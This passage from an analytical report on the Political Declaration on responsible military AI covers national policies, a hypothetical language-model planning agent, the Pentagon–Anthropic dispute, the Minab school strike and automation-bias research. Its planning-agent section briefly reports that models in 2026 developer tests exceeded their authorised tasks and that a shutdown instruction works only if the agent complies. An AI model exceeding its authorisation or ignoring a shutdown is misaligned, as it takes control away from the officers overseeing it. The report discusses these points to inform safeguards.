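Still, the sentence appears in a diplomatic statement and is not a rule for Japanese forces. When Japan explained how its defence ministry would reduce the risks of AI, it cited not the Declaration but the AI Guidelines for Business, which Japan had published for companies in April 2024. It added that the ministry would be "paying attention" to international discussions, presumably including the Declaration, which Japan said it strongly supports. This suggests that the Declaration gave Japanese diplomats a way to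 express their position, while the ministry took its working principles from domestic civilian policy.

Evidence from the other candidates is weaker. New Zealand, which joined in 2024, told the UN that building norms was important and that its defence force intended to pursue the opportunities of AI, but it described no defence AI policy. The four African states that had joined by November 2023 are not among the 31 governments whose replies the UN printed. They probably stood to gain the most from a ready-made list of measures, but there is no comparable account of what they did with it.

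India and Norway, which had not endorsed the Declaration as of March 2024, are a useful comparison with the endorsing states. India told the UN that it was developing a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, with principles on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. Norway adopted a strategy for AI in its defence sector in 2023.

The REAIM process may also deserve some of the credit. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report on five regional consultations that REAIM's organisers held in 2025, Afina found that governments had made "tangible progress" since 2024 on national AI strategies and rules for defence. Afina attributes this to the "catalytic effect" of regional dialogue. That claim needs the same caution as any made for the Declaration, because it rests largely on timing and the UN institute that published the report also ran the consultations.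 Still, the consultations reached many governments that the Declaration had not. The AI strategies of India and the Philippines were among those that came up.

TRANSCEND Media Service's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* credits both REAIM and the Declaration, calling them "incubators for policy action on the international stage". This is reasonable as a claim about diplomacy, since both initiatives drew attention to military AI before the General Assembly took up the subject, but it doesn't address what defence ministries do. India and Norway are probably better evidence on that, and they suggest that many ministries would have written AI policies on much the same topics without the Declaration.

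## What the Declaration offers for general-purpose and more capable AI

Even if the Declaration changed few policies, its measures could be a good guide to using newer and more capable AI. The text does not mention general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can do many tasks without being built for each one. But it applies to them, because Steene and Jenks define AI broadly enough to include any software that makes predictions or recommendations. Measures F to J matter most for safety, since they deal with whether people can understand, test and stop a system.

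### An illustration: a planning agent bought from a company

Suppose a defence ministry buys a language-model agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) to help plan an air campaign. The agent reads intelligence reports, proposes targets, and drafts schedules for aircraft and fuel. Officers approve or reject its plans.

The ministry should start with measure H, on well-defined uses, because measure I only requires testing within those uses. It could define the agent's job as drafting options for staff officers from a fixed set of databases. Steene and Jenks warn that the vaguer the use, the greater the chance of unintended results. But measure H also says that a system should be engineered for its use, and the company engineered this model to do almost anything. An officer who asks the planning agent to estimate civilian casualties is going beyond the tested use,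 even though the software hasn't changed. The ministry can't easily limit what people ask the agent, though it can limit which databases and tools the agent can use.

Under measure I, testers could run the agent on past campaigns and plant outdated or false reports to see whether they mislead it. But no set of tests covers every request, and the company will keep updating the model, so the version in use in June may not be the one that passed in March. The measure says states should check that critical safety features of "continuously updating" systems have not degraded, but it doesn't require a ministry to repeat its tests before installing an update. The ministry could refuse updates, but it would then miss security fixes.

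Measure F is harder to satisfy. It calls for defence personnel to be able to audit the methods and data behind a system, but the company holds the training data and may regard it as a trade secret. Auditors with full access would still have far more text than they could read, and they could not learn from it why the agent recommended a particular bridge. A contract could instead give the ministry the company's test results and a log of everything the agent read and did. These would be useful for auditing the agent's behaviour, but they would not satisfy measure F, which is about how the agent was developed.

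Under measure G, the officers also need training to understand the agent's limits and resist automation bias. This is harder with a language model than with older software, because the model can generate fluent justifications for choosing a bad target.

The safeguards against failure in Measure J depend on somebody noticing the fault. Steene and Jenks give the example of systems that monitor a space rocket and destroy it if something goes wrong. A bad campaign plan is harder to recognise than a rocket veering off course, because it looks much like a good plan. An instruction to shut down also works only if the agent complies. In developers' tests in 2026, models exceeded their authorised tasks, so the off switch should not depend on the model's cooperation. Cutting the agent's access to the ministry's networks would be safer than instructing it to stop, provided the staff can still plan without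 it.

In this example, the measures work fairly well for the software, people and procedures around the model, but less well for the model itself, which the ministry did not build and cannot fully inspect.

### "Any lawful use" and the Anthropic dispute

The United States is still formally an endorsing state, so its practice is a fair test of the Declaration's measures. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. It directs officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful uses. It also calls for the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

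The "any lawful use" standard does not by itself contradict measure H, since the Pentagon could still define a narrow use for each system it deploys. But only measure B concerns lawfulness, and a system that is lawful to use can still fall short of the other measures, for example if it is badly tested. The 30-day target is probably the bigger problem, because it leaves little time to rigorously test a model with open-ended uses.

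The standard conflicted with the policies of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that Claude became part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main decision support system for targeting, in late 2024. Early in 2026, reports emerged that American forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions those reports and says that military AI helped to identify moving targets "like in the case of Maduro", but neither statement establishes what Claude itself did.

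Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The dispute became public in February, when President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic sued.

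The courts have split on the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation, finding that the government had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". Her order still left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought on 20 November that the court would probably agree. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December.

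The Declaration would not have settled this dispute, because its measures are addressed only to states and give suppliers no role. A state that endorses it keeps full control over what its armed forces do with a model. Still, arguments on both sides fall under the measures. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a question for testing under measure I. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Measure J recommends the ability to shut a system down, but an unplanned shutdown is a failure that a ministry should guard against.

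Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. Vincent (2026) wrote in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the rest would follow within weeks and that the Pentagon was deploying frontier models (the most capable available) tuned for military use. Each replacement is a new system under measure I, even if it does the same job through the same interface, so a fast migration requires a lot of testing at once.

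### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It is not established that AI chose the school, though some early commentary blamed it.

The basic facts are fairly well established. The school stood on land that was once part of a military base. According to Futurism, American officials told The New York Times that an American missile hit the school, and that officers at Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had "created the target coordinates" from outdated intelligence. But more than 120 days later, the government had neither accepted blame directly nor released its findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

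American forces were certainly using AI to select targets. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, then proposes targets and weapons. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. But accounts differ on whether Maven selected the school. Klare writes that the site was on an AI-generated target list, but also that AI's role in the strike is unclear. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the compound had probably been on a list that human analysts compiled over decades. Claude's role is uncertain too. The New York Times (2026) reported that it "does not directly create targets", whereas The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day.

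A Bloomberg investigation in September provided a more convincing explanation. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who blamed old intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises these findings, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates the role of AI, which was only one of several causes the officials named.

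A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), reports that an American analyst had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. It also reports that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

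If that account is right, three of the five measures address what went wrong:

| Measure | Does it address the failure at Minab? |
|---|---|
| F (auditing) | Mostly no: it covers how a system was developed, and the error was in the intelligence that the system used |
| G (training) | Yes: users should have known that Maven might not flag outdated intelligence |
| H (defined uses) | Yes: staff and supplier had different ideas of what Maven was for |
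| I (testing) | Yes: a trial with deliberately outdated records could have exposed the problem |
| J (safeguards) | Only partly: there was little unintended behaviour to detect |

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) is relevant to the last row. In it, former officials say the AI systems used in Iran largely did what their makers programmed them to do. An off switch for misbehaving software would therefore not have saved the school.

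The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, though the report is thin evidence. The change may be sensible, because software that compares old and new satellite images could well have spotted the school. But verifying intelligence would be a new use that needs its own definition and tests. Without them, staff may again trust the software for a check it does not perform.

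### Can training reduce automation bias?

Measure G assumes that people who understand a system will trust it about as much as they should. The best recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was 25 or younger and had attended university, to match the cadets.

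Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source had "undergone extensive testing" or was still in testing.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. For trials with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

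Another result supports measure I. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the source was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The matched public made almost no distinction between the two. Testing is more useful if users know the results and act on them, as the cadets apparently did.

The experiment does not prove that training made the difference. Nobody assigned people to West Point at random, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public sample, when AI tools were far more familiar. General knowledge and experience of AI did not significantly predict who followed bad advice, which counts against the idea that understanding the technology solves the problem. Something about West Point may help, but the study doesn't show what. Samotin works at the academy, and Horowitz promoted the Declaration in government, so neither is a neutral judge of whether military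 training works.

The design also left out the error that investigators reportedly found at Minab. It measured only whether people follow a wrong recommendation, but some staff in Central Command seem to have relied on the absence of a warning. Better systems may increase such reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. A ministry that does well on testing may therefore need to work harder on training.

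Measure G also names the risk of trusting a machine too much but not the risk of trusting it too little. Participants ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and ignoring good advice can also kill people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

### A base for standards, or too general to constrain anyone?

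Steene and Jenks called the Declaration "an important first step, but still only a first step". On that view, measures F to J cover the right subjects but lack technical detail, such as how to retest a model after an update or what an agent's log must contain. The endorsing states can still add that detail, and the assurance group was the obvious place to do so before the process stopped.

The opposing view is that the measures are too general to constrain frontier models. They set no thresholds, such as an error rate above which a state should not deploy a system, and they do not require states to report incidents or allow outside verification. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a July 2026 commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that after grave harm to civilians, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.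 The Declaration contains no such rule either. The European Union's AI Act does not fill the gap because, as Constantin notes, it excludes defence.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in O'Connor's article that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. A system could pass every test under measure I and still not help to win the war.

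The critics have the better argument on constraint, but the measures are not useless. Good technical standards might have shown before the war that Maven could not be relied on to flag an outdated record. But they would not have required the Pentagon to publish its findings about Minab or tell other users of the software what went wrong.

Outside verification is the hardest missing measure to add, since few armed forces would let foreigners inspect their targeting systems. Sharing confidential incident reports among endorsing states looks more achievable, and some of those states have a direct interest in it. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), so its members need to know whether their staff are making the same assumption about what the software checks.
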